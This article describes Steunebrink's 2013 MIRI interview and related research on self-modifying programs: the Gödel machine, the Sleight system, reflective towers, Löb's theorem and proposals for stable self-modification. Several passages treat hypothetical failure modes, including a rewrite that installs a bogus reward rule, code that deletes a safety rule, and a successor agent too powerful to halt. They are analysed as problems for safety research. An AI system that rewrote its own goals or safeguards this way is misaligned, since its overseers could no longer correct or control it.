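# Bas Steunebrink's MIRI interview on self-reflective programs

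## The interview and the Gödel machine

On 25 October 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, published *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview about programs that inspect and rewrite their own code. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, conducted the interview. Steunebrink was a postdoctoral researcher in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA. He had completed his doctorate at Utrecht in 2010 with a dissertation on artificial emotions, and was more broadly interested in how intelligent agents cope with limited time and computing resources.

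The interview opens with the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. It then covers Sleight, Steunebrink's programming system for running self-reflective code, and whether a program should change itself live or change a copy. It ends with how a system could keep changing for a long time and stay stable. Steunebrink was building a Gödel machine at the time and told Muehlhauser that he was "collaborating and consulting with MIRI" on it.

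A self-modifying program changes its own instructions or knowledge. Programmers once wrote such programs routinely because memory was expensive and code that overwrote itself used less of it. Cheaper memory removed that incentive, and the practice also had a bad record. In *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (2012), a chapter in a collection edited by Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber explain that human programmers find it very hard to foresee all the consequences of a self-modification, especially over long timespans. Many modern programming languages therefore restrict a program's access to its own internals. Steunebrink argued for reviving the technique because people no longer had to foresee those consequences themselves. Automated reasoning software had matured, so the machine could work out when, where and how to change its own code.

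A Gödel machine searches for formal proofs about its own utility. In logic, a formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom (something the system takes as given) or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a simple routine can check the list line by line. A utility function, a concept from economics, is a formal rule that scores how good a state or future is for the system.

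### Schmidhuber's design

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) named the design after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. In Steunebrink's terms, the machine has a solver, which does the useful work, and a searcher, which looks for rewrites that are provably worth making. A scheduler divides running time between the two. The solver can be any problem-solving program, such as a reinforcement learner, which adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. All three parts are ordinary code in the machine's memory, and a rewrite may replace any of them, including the searcher that found the rewrite.

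Before the search can start, the programmer has to write down everything the searcher may reason from. Some axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's state. Others specify which inputs count as reward and what resources each instruction uses, or record what the programmer knows about the environment. The programmer also includes the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability, the initial contents of memory, and the utility function. The memory contents can include the software itself despite the apparent circularity because, as Schmidhuber points out, software can contain a routine that prints its own code.

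The searcher then tries "proof techniques", small programs whose output is a proof. In phase $i$ it runs every technique $w$ whose prior probability $P(w)$ is at least $2^{-i}$, for at most $2^i P(w)$ steps each. Short techniques have higher prior probability and so get more time. If some technique would need $f$ steps to produce the proof, the whole search needs on the order of $f/P(w)$ steps. Schmidhuber calls this order-optimal, since the factor $1/P(w)$ does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. The factor can still be enormous. For a technique of 20 instructions drawn from a repertoire of 10, it is $10^{20}$. The machine may later rewrite its searcher to make the search faster, but it has to find its first proof with the original searcher.

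What the proof must be about depends on the utility function. Schmidhuber's standard example is expected future reward:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the complete state of the machine, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ the end of the machine's life, which its own actions may postpone. $E_\mu$ is the average over the ways the environment might respond, weighted by a probability distribution $\mu$ that the machine may know only in part. A programmer can use something else, such as the worst case instead of the average, as long as it can be formalized.

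The searcher stores its current candidate for a rewrite as a program named *switchprog*. A single bit, *switchbit*, starts at 0, and *switchprog* can run only once the bit is 1. The searcher may set the bit only after it has proved a statement of the following form, the target theorem:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

The sign $\oplus$ means "the same state, except that". The formula means that at time $t_1$, the machine's expected utility is higher if it switches than if it carries on. It includes $t_1$ because checking and switching take time. When the searcher has proved this, a small routine checks that enough time remains before $t_1$, sets the bit, waits until $t_1$ has passed and hands control to *switchprog*.

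The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of leaving the bit at 0, which means the machine keeps running its present software, including the searcher. That value already includes the value of every later rewrite the searcher would find and install. Schmidhuber argues that the machine therefore does not just take the first improvement and get stuck there, even though the inequality includes only one candidate. He derives a global optimality theorem from this: if the axioms are consistent, executing a *switchprog* that has passed the test has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The same reasoning applies after the switch, so if a rewrite replaces the searcher, the left-hand side must include the value of whatever the new searcher will do.

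A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how the rule works. It assumes that searching takes no steps. A machine has 1,000 steps left, and each task takes 10 steps and earns one point, so with no rewrite it earns 100 points. The searcher then finds a rewrite that takes 100 steps to carry out and cuts each task to 5 steps. That leaves 900 steps, which earn 180 points. But suppose this rewrite deletes the searcher, which would have found a different rewrite at step 200 that also takes 100 steps and cuts each task to 2. Waiting for the second rewrite earns 200/10 = 20 points before it and 700/2 = 350 after it, or 370 in all. The machine therefore compares 180 with 370 and rejects the first rewrite.

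Suppose the first rewrite doesn't change the searcher and the second discovery still comes at step 200. The machine spends 100 steps on the first rewrite, earns 20 points in the next 100 steps at the faster rate, and then gets the same 350. The total is 370 again, a tie. The target theorem requires a strict improvement, so the machine still rejects the rewrite. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version with $\geq$ in place of $>$, under which the machine accepts any change that provably makes things no worse, including this one.

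A real Gödel machine has no list of its future discoveries, which is probably the hardest part of the problem and one the toy example leaves out. To accept a rewrite that removes the searcher, the machine has to prove an upper bound on what the searcher could still have achieved. A rewrite that keeps the search going is easier to justify, because the later discoveries count on both sides of the inequality. Schmidhuber similarly notes that a proof need not compute either utility, only show which is higher. For example, the machine may be able to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the few steps it takes, however much utility it earns over the rest of its lifetime. He expects limited rewrites to be easier to prove useful than total ones, and in many cases he does not expect the machine to give up proof search. It may do so when there is nothing left to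 gain, for example when repeating one rewarding action forever earns the most.

"Globally optimal" therefore means less than it sounds. It refers to a comparison between switching now and waiting, for a given utility function, set of axioms and initial searcher. The comparison excludes any better program that this searcher would never have reached. The axioms must also be true, not just consistent, because a machine with a false axiom about its own hardware could prove that a ruinous rewrite is useful.

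### The 2011 revision

Eight years after Schmidhuber's paper, nobody had fully implemented the Gödel machine, as far as he knew. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) reviewed the specification as programmers trying to implement it and found three faults. The utility function sums over time steps, which is tricky to implement and glosses over some subtleties. The target theorem is separate from its proof and compares two values of a bit without making explicit how that bit relates to running *switchprog*. It is also not obvious how to represent the environment, the probabilities, the lifetime and the reward function inside the machine's state.

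Their repair rests on the continuation, an explicit representation of what a program will do next. Programmers are more familiar with its opposite, the call stack, which records how a program got to where it is. A continuation is usually only partly worked out. If a program is about to run A, then test B, then run C or D depending on the result, its continuation contains the test and both branches, but there is no point in expanding C or D before the result of B is in. "Time steps" in the 2003 formula had really meant executions of elementary instructions, so a representation of the instructions to come is already a window on future time. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber could drop the clock and the lifetime from the utility function and define it step by step:

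$$u_{\bar s}(s, c) = E_{\mu_s, M_s}[u'], \qquad u'(env) = r_{\bar s}(s, env) + E_{\kappa_c, K_c}[\,u_{\bar s} \mid env\,]$$

This is the expected utility of running continuation $c$ from state $s$. $M$ is the set of environments that the machine holds possible, and $\mu$ gives their probabilities. $K$ is the set of states and continuations that could follow the next instruction, with probabilities $\kappa$. The function takes the reward of the present state, adds the expected utility of whatever comes next, and repeats. It stops when $K$ is empty, which is what the end of the machine's life now amounts to. Most instructions have only one possible outcome, a state $s'$ with continuation $c'$, and for those the formula shrinks to

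$$u_{\bar s}(s, c) = E_{\mu_s, M_s}[\,r_{\bar s}(s, \cdot)\,] + u_{\bar s}(s', c')$$

Even the reward term is usually zero, because a reinforcement learner gets its rewards from the environment and few instructions read input.

The subscripts show where each ingredient is stored. The state $\bar s$ is the machine as it is now, which does the evaluating, and $s$ is the state under evaluation. The utility function $u$ and the reward rule $r$ always come from $\bar s$. In the toy machine, a *switchprog* might take 100 steps, stop doing tasks, and install a new reward rule that gives a million points for every step. The rewritten machine would score 900 million points by the new rule but nothing by the present one, because it would complete no tasks after the switch. If the evaluation used the new rule, this would be the best rewrite available, and the machine could replace its utility function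 with anything. Schmidhuber had given the same assurance in 2003, when he replied to a question about "bogus" utility functions that the machine can change its utility function only when the change is provably better by the old one.

The model of the environment, by contrast, comes from the state being evaluated. A continuation worth considering will act on the environment and update the machine's model of it, and an evaluation that used the old model would miss the effect. But a *switchprog* can change any part of the state, so it might keep the reward rule and install a model that gives high probability to environments with high rewards. Neither the 2011 paper nor the 2012 chapter discusses this problem. The formula conditions the later steps on the environment assumed at the earlier one, which may be meant to prevent it, but Steunebrink and Schmidhuber do not say so explicitly.

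With continuations in hand, the new target theorem can name the rewrite directly:

$$u_{\bar s}(s, \{wait\_until_s(t);\ switchprog()\}) \;>\; u_{\bar s}(s, \{scheduler_s()\})$$

On the left, the machine waits until time $t$ and runs *switchprog*. On the right, the scheduler continues alternating between solver and searcher, so the comparison is still with all later discoveries, as in the 2003 version. Since *switchprog* may overwrite the scheduler, its last instruction has to start the old scheduler or a new one if the machine still needs one.

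Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe two ways to search for a proof. In a top-down search, the searcher generates a candidate *switchprog*, which might apply the optimization tricks of a modern compiler, and picks a switching time $t$ no earlier than the evaluation is expected to finish. It then runs both continuations on a sandboxed copy of the current state until it proves or disproves the inequality. If the inequality is false or time runs out, it starts over with another candidate. If the inequality holds, the machine replaces its current state with the copy, waits until $t$ and runs *switchprog*. In a bottom-up search, the searcher derives theorems from the axioms and checks whether any of them is equivalent to the target. The two methods can be mixed, which is why the paper's title includes the word "family".

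The top-down way cannot rely only on trial runs in the sandbox. Schmidhuber observed in 2003 that a naive test of a behaviour's lifelong value would take the whole lifetime, so at some point the searcher has to stop running the two futures and reason about how they would turn out.

### Limits, and the state of the work in 2013

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the proof requirement limits the machine. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and these may include statements that a particular rewrite is useful. A Gödel machine cannot make such rewrites, even with unlimited computing power. One with limited resources also misses every rewrite whose proof is too long to find in the time and memory available, which is likely to be the tighter constraint in practice. One can even construct environments and utility functions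 for which the machine can never prove any target theorem. On the website Serious Science, Schmidhuber repeats that Gödel machines cannot overcome the limits of computability and theorem proving. Real hardware also makes errors, so a proof carried out on it is correct only with some probability.

His defence is that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, then humans "cannot do much either". This seems hasty. People often adopt improvements they cannot prove, by trying them and keeping what works, and so did Schmidhuber's own earlier programs. His success-story algorithm let a learner modify itself freely and from time to time undid the changes that had not led to faster reward. Schmidhuber considers it much weaker in theory than the Gödel machine, since a change that survives need not be the best one. But it ran, and it solved a complex task in an environment the learner could only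 partly observe.

Another limit is that the machine depends on whoever writes its utility function. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber call it "always harmless" to gödelize an existing problem solver, that is, to turn it into a Gödel machine. Until the first rewrite, the searcher only uses a fixed share of the running time, say half, and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. What happens after the first rewrite depends on the utility function, and they caution that a machine with a badly chosen one will converge to a "poor" program. The toy machine gets a point for each task it finishes. If its programmer forgot to require that the tasks be done well, a rewrite that does them quickly and badly can pass the proof test with a valid proof.

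The machine was still under construction at the time of the interview. In 2011 Steunebrink and Schmidhuber had a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with a language invented for writing the solver, searcher and scheduler. Two years later Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that the technical problem of letting a program inspect and change itself at any moment "can be considered solved", with Sleight as the result. He was now working on encoding the system's operational semantics, the exact rules by which each instruction changes its state, within a program that the system itself runs. These rules correspond to the hardware axioms of the 2003 design, and a searcher cannot prove theorems about its own code without them. Steunebrink thought the rules extremely simple but saw possible theoretical hurdles, including the implications of Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system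 can prove about its own proofs. He also did not yet know how well existing theorem provers would work for proofs about running code that has limited resources and contains the prover itself.

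## How a running program can inspect and change itself

Before a searcher can prove anything about its own code, it must be able to read that code while running and change it without crashing. Most programs can do neither. A processor executes only machine instructions, so a program in any other language needs a compiler, which translates it beforehand, or an interpreter, which reads it and carries it out step by step. A virtual machine is in effect an interpreter for the instructions of a simulated computer.

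An interpreter must keep records as it runs a program. Its registers hold what it is working on now, and an environment lists the current values of the variables. The call stack lists the procedures that have started but not finished, so that the interpreter can return to the right place when each one ends. If a procedure *plan* calls *estimate*, and *estimate* calls *add*, the stack has three entries. When *add* finishes, the interpreter removes its entry and resumes *estimate*. Normally a program cannot access any of these records.

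A program running in Sleight can inspect and change itself. Steunebrink described the system to Muehlhauser as a compiler from Scheme, a small dialect of the language Lisp, together with a virtual machine that runs the compiled code. That code can read and alter the virtual machine's internal registers, including the call stack and all variable assignments. Every piece of Sleight code is the value of some variable, so a program with access to its variables also has access to its own source code. For example, it could store a faster procedure under the name *estimate*, and later calls would use the new one. Sleight also runs several processes at once, each of which can inspect and modify the others. This suits a Gödel machine, which has a solver, a searcher and a scheduler.

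Steunebrink distinguishes what a program can inspect in itself from when it can do so. The designer has to decide, for example, whether a process can read the call stacks of other processes, or its own, and what it may do to them. But inspection also happens at a particular moment and takes time. Steunebrink imagines a machine that works all day and gets access to its internal registers at 2:00 every night, so that it can adjust itself based on the day's events. It may change anything. But if something goes wrong at 2:05, the machine can't correct it for almost 24 hours.

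Sleight divides the machine's operation into extremely small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an average desktop computer in 2013, this gave about 50 million chances per second to start an inspection, or one every 20 nanoseconds, which is about 60 clock cycles on a 3-gigahertz processor. The inspection itself takes longer than that, and a proof about the result may take longer still.

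By default, Sleight pauses a process while another piece of code inspects it. A programmer who wants to watch the process change can instead have Sleight interrupt it, save a pointer to its internal state and resume it immediately. When a process inspects itself this way, the inspection can change the result. For example, a routine that counts the entries on its own call stack may add an entry by starting to count. Steunebrink compared self-inspection to watching a live, very detailed scan of your own brain while being able to rewire it, and wondered whether the ability was powerful or "merely dangerous and stupid".

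### The reflective tower

Work on self-inspecting programs goes back to the early 1980s. Smith (1984) argued in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* that a system that reasons about itself needs both a way to refer to its own parts and a theory to make sense of them. In Smith's language, 3-Lisp, that theory is a meta-circular interpreter, meaning an interpreter for 3-Lisp that is itself written in 3-Lisp.

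Since the interpreter is a 3-Lisp program, it too needs an interpreter, and so does that one, which creates an infinite "reflective tower". *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983), a draft of the conference paper by des Rivières and Smith (1984), numbers the levels from the bottom. The user's program is at level 0, the interpreter that runs it is at level 1, and so on. All the interpreters have the same code, but each has its own state. A user can write a reflective procedure, whose body runs one level up, as if it were part of the interpreter. The procedure receives the user's program as data: the expression being evaluated, the environment and the continuation.

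Des Rivières showed that a computer doesn't have to run infinitely many interpreters, which would be impossible, because most levels only interpret the standard interpreter code. Des Rivières calls these levels "boring". A program's "degree of introspection" is the number of the highest level that is not boring. An ordinary program has degree 1. A program whose reflective procedures run at level 1 has degree 2, because level 2 has to interpret the user's code as well as the standard code. Given an implementation that can run any program of degree 1, a program of degree $n$ needs only $n-1$ real copies of the interpreter between it and that implementation.

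Each copy typically slows the program by orders of magnitude, so it is better to start with no copies, construct the state of the next level up when the program first needs it, and drop that level once it is boring. Dropping a level is the hard part, because code the user ran there may have left what des Rivières calls a "time bomb", a change that has no effect until much later. In general, it seems very difficult to tell whether one is there.

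Steunebrink objected to the tower more because of its semantics than its speed. Level 1 defines the rules by which a program at level 0 runs, and level 2 defines the rules for level 1. If the levels never end, the machine's operational semantics must be circular or have no foundation. This would be a serious problem for a Gödel machine, whose proofs start from axioms about what each instruction does. In practice, every tower ends in a black-box interpreter whose internal state no program can reach.

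I think the objection is right about one way of explaining the tower and too strong about towers in general.

3-Lisp is indeed explained in terms of itself. But Wand and Friedman also objected that existing accounts used reflection to explain reflection, and in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (1988) they gave a non-circular description of the infinite tower in terms of ordinary mathematical functions. Their account uses a metacontinuation, the same device Steunebrink used to get rid of the tower.

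### One interpreter and a stack

A metacontinuation is a stack of interpreter states, one for each level above the one now running. Only one interpreter exists. To move up a level, it pops the top state off the stack and continues from it. This is reification, which turns the state of the running program into data. To move down, the interpreter pushes its current state onto the stack and loads the state of the level below. This step is called reflection in the tower literature, a narrower use of the word than in "self-reflection". Steunebrink calls the arrangement a "reflective bungalow".

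Suppose a program is about to compute $x+3$ and print the result, and $x$ is 4. The stack contains three states, A, B and C, for levels 1, 2 and 3.

| Moment | What the interpreter is running | Stack, top first |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The program, with $x=4$ | A, B, C |
| After the pop (reification) | Level 1, from state A, with the program as data | B, C |
| After the push (reflection) | The program, with $x=10$ | A, B, C |

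When the program calls a reflective procedure, the interpreter packages the expression $x+3$, the environment in which $x$ is 4, and the continuation "print the result". It then pops A, and the body of the procedure runs at level 1 with the package as its input. If the procedure changes $x$ to 10 and restarts the program, the interpreter pushes the state of level 1 back onto the stack and loads the altered package, and the program prints 13.

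If the procedure returns without restarting the program, the interpreter stays at level 1. Wand and Friedman demonstrate this in their language, Brown. A user at the level-0 prompt enters a command that abandons the current level, and the reply appears at level 1. The user can repeat the command to reach level 2, level 3 and so on indefinitely, because Brown creates the state of each new level only when the user reaches it.

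Steunebrink credited the metacontinuation to the language Brown and a later one, Blond. For Brown, he cited papers by Friedman and Wand from 1984 and 1986. The 1984 model had no reflective tower. The metacontinuation comes from the 1986 work, which was published in full in 1988. Danvy and Malmkjaer's *BLOND* (1988) provides a non-reflective simulator of a reflective tower.

Steunebrink added fine-grained interruption, which also makes it easier to write a scheduler. This too had a precedent in Refci, the language presented in *Language Extension via First-class Interpreters* (Simmons, Jefferson and Friedman, 1992). Refci's users can extend the interpreter so that it checks for an interrupt before each evaluation. In the paper's example, someone types a dollar sign while the machine is computing the factorial of 5, looks at the expression it has reached, and lets it finish. Steunebrink wanted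 the running processes themselves to determine when interruptions happen.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber described a simpler way to get complete self-inspection in their 2011 paper. The Gödel machine's scheduler runs inside a meta-circular Scheme evaluator, and that evaluator runs inside another. Scheme suits the method because its programs are lists, the same kind of data that they process. The method doesn't require a special virtual machine, but Steunebrink and Schmidhuber call it "pretty inefficient". If each evaluator made a program 50 times slower, the two together would make every step of the proof search 2,500 times slower.

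### How much of the problem is solved

Steunebrink's claim to have solved the technical problem of self-reflection at any time seems fair for code that runs in Sleight, but such self-reflection is harder to achieve for software in general. One step in a high-level language usually takes many machine instructions, and a program stopped partway through may be in a state that has no meaning in the high-level language. Rideau (2026), in *Climbing Up the Semantic Tower*, calls the moments when the state does have meaning "safe points", and proposes a standard function that runs an interrupted computation on to a safe point without using too many resources or waiting for input. The gaps between Sleight's blocks are presumably safe points by design. Other systems also have safe points, but each uses its own method for one implementation of one language, and Rideau's general protocol is still largely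 unimplemented.

Sleight also seems to limit what its programs can rewrite. Steunebrink said that a process can easily cripple itself but that "the VM cannot be crashed". If so, programs can presumably change the registers that the virtual machine exposes but not the code that implements it, since one bad edit to that code could crash it. The virtual machine would then be a black box, and a Gödel machine in Sleight could replace its solver, searcher and scheduler but still be stuck with a slow virtual machine.

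Steunebrink and Schmidhuber thought that the Gödel machine should ultimately be written in assembly language, a readable form of a processor's own instructions. On ordinary hardware, instructions and data share the same memory, so a program can overwrite its own instructions without special machinery, although it cannot change the processor itself. The Gödel machine could also work with any compiled solver, without needing the source code. But somebody would have to encode the processor's instruction set as axioms, and the program would lose the protection of a virtual machine that it cannot crash.

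Access to code also does not show which changes are good. A process that can rewrite its scheduler can just as easily delete it. In July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, proved several results about the difference between being able to make a change and knowing whether to make it. They study programs that contain a body and a stored description from which the program can rebuild its full source code. In each round, such a program $e$ produces a successor

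$$e' = M(V(f_T(e)))$$

where $f_T$ simulates the program for at most $T$ steps, $V$ evaluates the result and $M$ modifies the code.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can reach any source code in a finite number of rewrites. In the proof, the evaluator simply accepts every change, and the program goes through all possible strings until the desired code appears as stored data, then switches to it. They also use Rice's theorem, a general result about what one program can determine about the behaviour of others, to prove that no procedure can decide for every possible successor whether it is an improvement. A system can still judge particular rewrites, and they suggest judging them by what happens within the $T$ simulated steps, although this leaves open what happens afterwards.

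Another of their theorems runs in the opposite direction. If a finite system can make any edit to itself that it computes, and gets none of its code from outside, then it must contain a description of its whole body and a means of expanding that description. They prove this using the empty edit, which changes nothing. To produce the right successor, the system has to output its entire source code, so it must have a complete description of itself. This argument works if every change writes out a new program in full. But a program can overwrite one memory cell without reading the rest, so the proof does not seem to cover the kind of change that Sleight allows. Sleight may fall outside the theorem anyway, because its virtual machine gives programs access to their own code, and Zhang and colleagues exclude systems that get their code from their surroundings.

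The results also matter for safety, because if every part of the source code can change, so can a rule meant to keep the program safe. The evaluator may reject any rewrite that removes the rule, much as a Gödel machine uses its old utility function to evaluate a new one, but the evaluator is also code that can change. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an unconditional guarantee has to come from something the program cannot write to. Sleight's virtual machine could serve this purpose, so the limit that makes it a less complete Gödel machine might also make it a safer one. The theorem shows only that some sequence of rewrites would remove the rule, not that a system with a sensible evaluator would ever make those rewrites.

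Zhang and colleagues conjecture that recursive self-improvement, in which a system also gets better at finding further improvements, can continue without human help only if the system has this kind of access to itself. They reviewed studies of large language models, some of which conflict, and did no experiments. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour. Song and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models and found no sign of such privileged access. Some agents already rewrite the software around a language model, but Zhang and colleagues found no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

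The review doesn't test the conjecture. A test would have to compare systems with full self-access to systems without it and see which keep improving. The definition may also be too strict to matter much in practice. An agent that could open a file with its own weights and run the code that trains them could modify itself extensively, but the theorem would not apply to it because it would be getting its description from outside.

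## Whether a program can trust its changed version

A program that can rewrite any of its code can also rewrite the code that sets its goals. Towards the end of the interview, Muehlhauser asked how an agent could keep the same goals and the same constraints on its behaviour while modifying itself to achieve those goals more effectively. He called this the problem of "stable self-modification".

The Gödel machine offers part of an answer, because it judges every rewrite by its current utility function. But this protects its goals only if the rewrites it proves useful really are useful, and a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove that what it proves is true.

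### Changing the running system or a copy

Muehlhauser's question arose from an exchange about where self-modification takes place. A program works in vivo when it operates on the running system, and ex vivo when it operates on a copy or successor. Steunebrink pointed out that the distinction applies separately to inspection and modification.

An agent that inspects itself in vivo reads its own registers while they are in use. Automated reasoning software commonly assumes that its data won't change while it reasons, but these registers do. For example, a program searching for proofs might prove that a certain memory cell is empty and then store the proof in that cell, which makes the conclusion false. In ex vivo inspection, the agent instead gets occasional snapshots of its registers. Steunebrink thought snapshots were probably easier to deal with, but they go out of date, so the agent has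 to show that nothing relevant has changed since the snapshot was taken.

An agent that modifies its own software in vivo may be unable to undo a mistake, because the mistake could disable the agent, including the code it would have used to undo it. Ex vivo modification, which Steunebrink compared to producing fitter offspring, leaves the original intact, but a flawed version is then a separate agent. Halting that agent may be technically impossible if it is powerful, or it may be unethical.

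A design can combine testing on a copy with changing the running program in vivo. The top-down Gödel machine of 2011 tests a candidate rewrite on a sandboxed copy, then replaces the running state with that copy, leaving no original to fall back on. Steunebrink found in vivo methods more interesting, partly because they are difficult and dangerous, but said it was not yet clear which methods would work best in practice.

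A program that modifies a copy of itself still has to trust the changed copy. If it could predict everything its successor would do, it would have little reason to build one, so it has to approve the successor on general grounds. The obvious grounds are that the successor will also act only on what it can prove.

### Löb's theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this reasoning in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), which Muehlhauser and Steunebrink both cited. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, which approve further similar agents, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system $T$, takes an action only if $T$ proves that the action leads to its goal, and is considering a successor that follows the same rule. The agent knows that the successor will act only after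 $T$ has proved "this action leads to the goal". To conclude that the action leads to the goal, the agent must infer "$\varphi$" from "$T$ proves $\varphi$".

Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement "$T$ proves $\varphi$", and $T \vdash \varphi$ for the fact that it does. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, covers any formal system that contains enough arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check:

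$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

The proof relies on three conditions, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as the source of the trouble. First, if $T$ proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable in $T$ (necessitation). Second, $T$ proves that if an implication and its premise are both provable in $T$, so is the conclusion (axiom K). Third, $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \Box\Box\varphi$ (axiom 4). The proof also needs a self-referential sentence $\psi$, of the kind Gödel constructed, that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$.

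1. $T$ proves $\psi \rightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$. By necessitation and axiom K, it also proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow (\Box\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi)$.
2. Axiom 4 supplies $\Box\Box\psi$ whenever $\Box\psi$ holds, so $T$ proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
3. Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Then $T$ proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$.
4. That statement is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$, and by necessitation $\Box\psi$. Step 3 then gives $\varphi$.

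An agent that demands $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every $\varphi$ before approving a successor can therefore get this assurance only if $T$ proves every $\varphi$, including $0=1$. Limiting the demand to statements of the form "action $b$ leads to the goal" doesn't help, because $T$ would then prove that every action leads to the goal. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes the result as a proof system being unable to trust itself about a statement "except when it already knows the answer".

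This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises before the agent changes anything. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering a rewrite cannot even affirm that its current reasoning is sound.

An agent can trust a weaker system than its own. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic. $T_1$ adds, for every $\varphi$, the axiom that if $T_0$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$, and $T_2$ does the same for $T_1$. An agent that reasons in $T_2$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T_1$, which can approve one that reasons in $T_0$. The agent that reasons in $T_0$ cannot approve another like itself. Each successor can also prove less than the agent before it. For example, $T_1$ proves that $T_0$ is consistent, which $T_0$ cannot prove. Starting from $T_{1000}$ allows a thousand such changes, but each one weakens the agent's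 reasoning, which the changes were meant to improve.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a workaround called parametric polymorphism, in which every generation can use the same theory. In a simple version, the theory contains a symbol $\kappa$ for an unspecified natural number, and a weaker form of self-trust for every formula $\varphi$:

$$\kappa > 0 \rightarrow (\Box\varphi(\kappa) \rightarrow \varphi(\kappa - 1))$$

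Suppose each agent acts only after proving that nothing will go wrong for $\kappa$ steps. Its successor starts one step later and must meet the same requirement, so the successor will have proved its own action safe for $\kappa$ steps. From that proof, the parent may conclude only that the action is safe for $\kappa - 1$ steps. But the parent has checked the first step itself, which brings the total to $\kappa$, so it can approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. The principle that lets the parent rely on the successor's proof is consistent because it lowers $\kappa$ by one each time. It is trivially true when $\kappa$ is 0, and if the theory is sound for one value of $\kappa$, the principle is true for the next.

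The drawback is that the countdown only works with some goals. A program can have the goal "Keep the reactor cool for $\kappa$ steps", but not "Finish the bridge within $\kappa$ steps", because $\kappa$ could be 0 and the bridge would have to be finished already. A Gödel machine also needs to handle probabilities and expected utility, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had only a very crude extension to these.

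Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, also at MIRI, studied self-modifying agents that act on proofs in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014). They found that simple designs can fail by trusting themselves too little, which leaves an agent unable to justify even obviously safe rewrites, or too much, which can lead it to put off a task forever. For example, an agent may want a button pressed at some point but prefer to wait if waiting provably leads to the same result. It reasons that tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, so it can safely wait today. Each later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

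The Gödel machine also acts on proofs, and too little self-trust could block even Schmidhuber's modest example of a rewrite that makes the proof searcher faster. Later rewrites count on both sides of the target theorem's comparison, but they don't necessarily cancel out, because a faster searcher finds them sooner. Finding them sooner is an advantage only if they are real improvements, and all the machine knows about them in advance is that it will have proved them useful. With a finite lifetime, it could in principle check every proof the searcher might write in the time left, but this would take far longer than the lifetime.

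Other proposals restrict the successor or change the kind of reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the successor think but not act, which makes it a theorem-proving assistant. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. This solves the problem for some systems, but a Gödel machine limited this way could no longer rewrite all of its own code.

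*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and presents two that stay consistent. These two may be better models of a reflective agent's beliefs. But they don't directly repair a Gödel machine, because it acts on proofs, and the three conditions hold for provability in any ordinary system with enough arithmetic.

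*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a program that estimates quantities from heuristic arguments, which later arguments can overturn. Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to such a program, so the estimator might be able to trust itself. Investigating this properly would require a much clearer picture of how the estimator would work.

### Three objections to relying on proof

By 2016 Steunebrink had become much more critical of proof as a basis for safety. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, published that year, he, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, who invented the Gödel machine, argued that three problems "fatally" threaten the trust people can place in proof. They made the case for experience-based AI, in which a system tries out many small changes instead of proving each one in advance.

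Steunebrink and colleagues first object that a proof holds only under its assumptions, and that assumptions about the real world are always idealized, inaccurate and incomplete. Suppose the toy machine from earlier has an axiom that input arrives instantly. It proves that halving its computing time per task will nearly double its output, and spends 100 steps on the rewrite. If a slow network is what really limits its output, those steps are wasted even though the proof is valid. Steunebrink and colleagues call such proofs "worthless" for the system's role in its environment. They want evidence that a system will keep trying to fulfil its purpose in circumstances nobody specified, including hostile ones.

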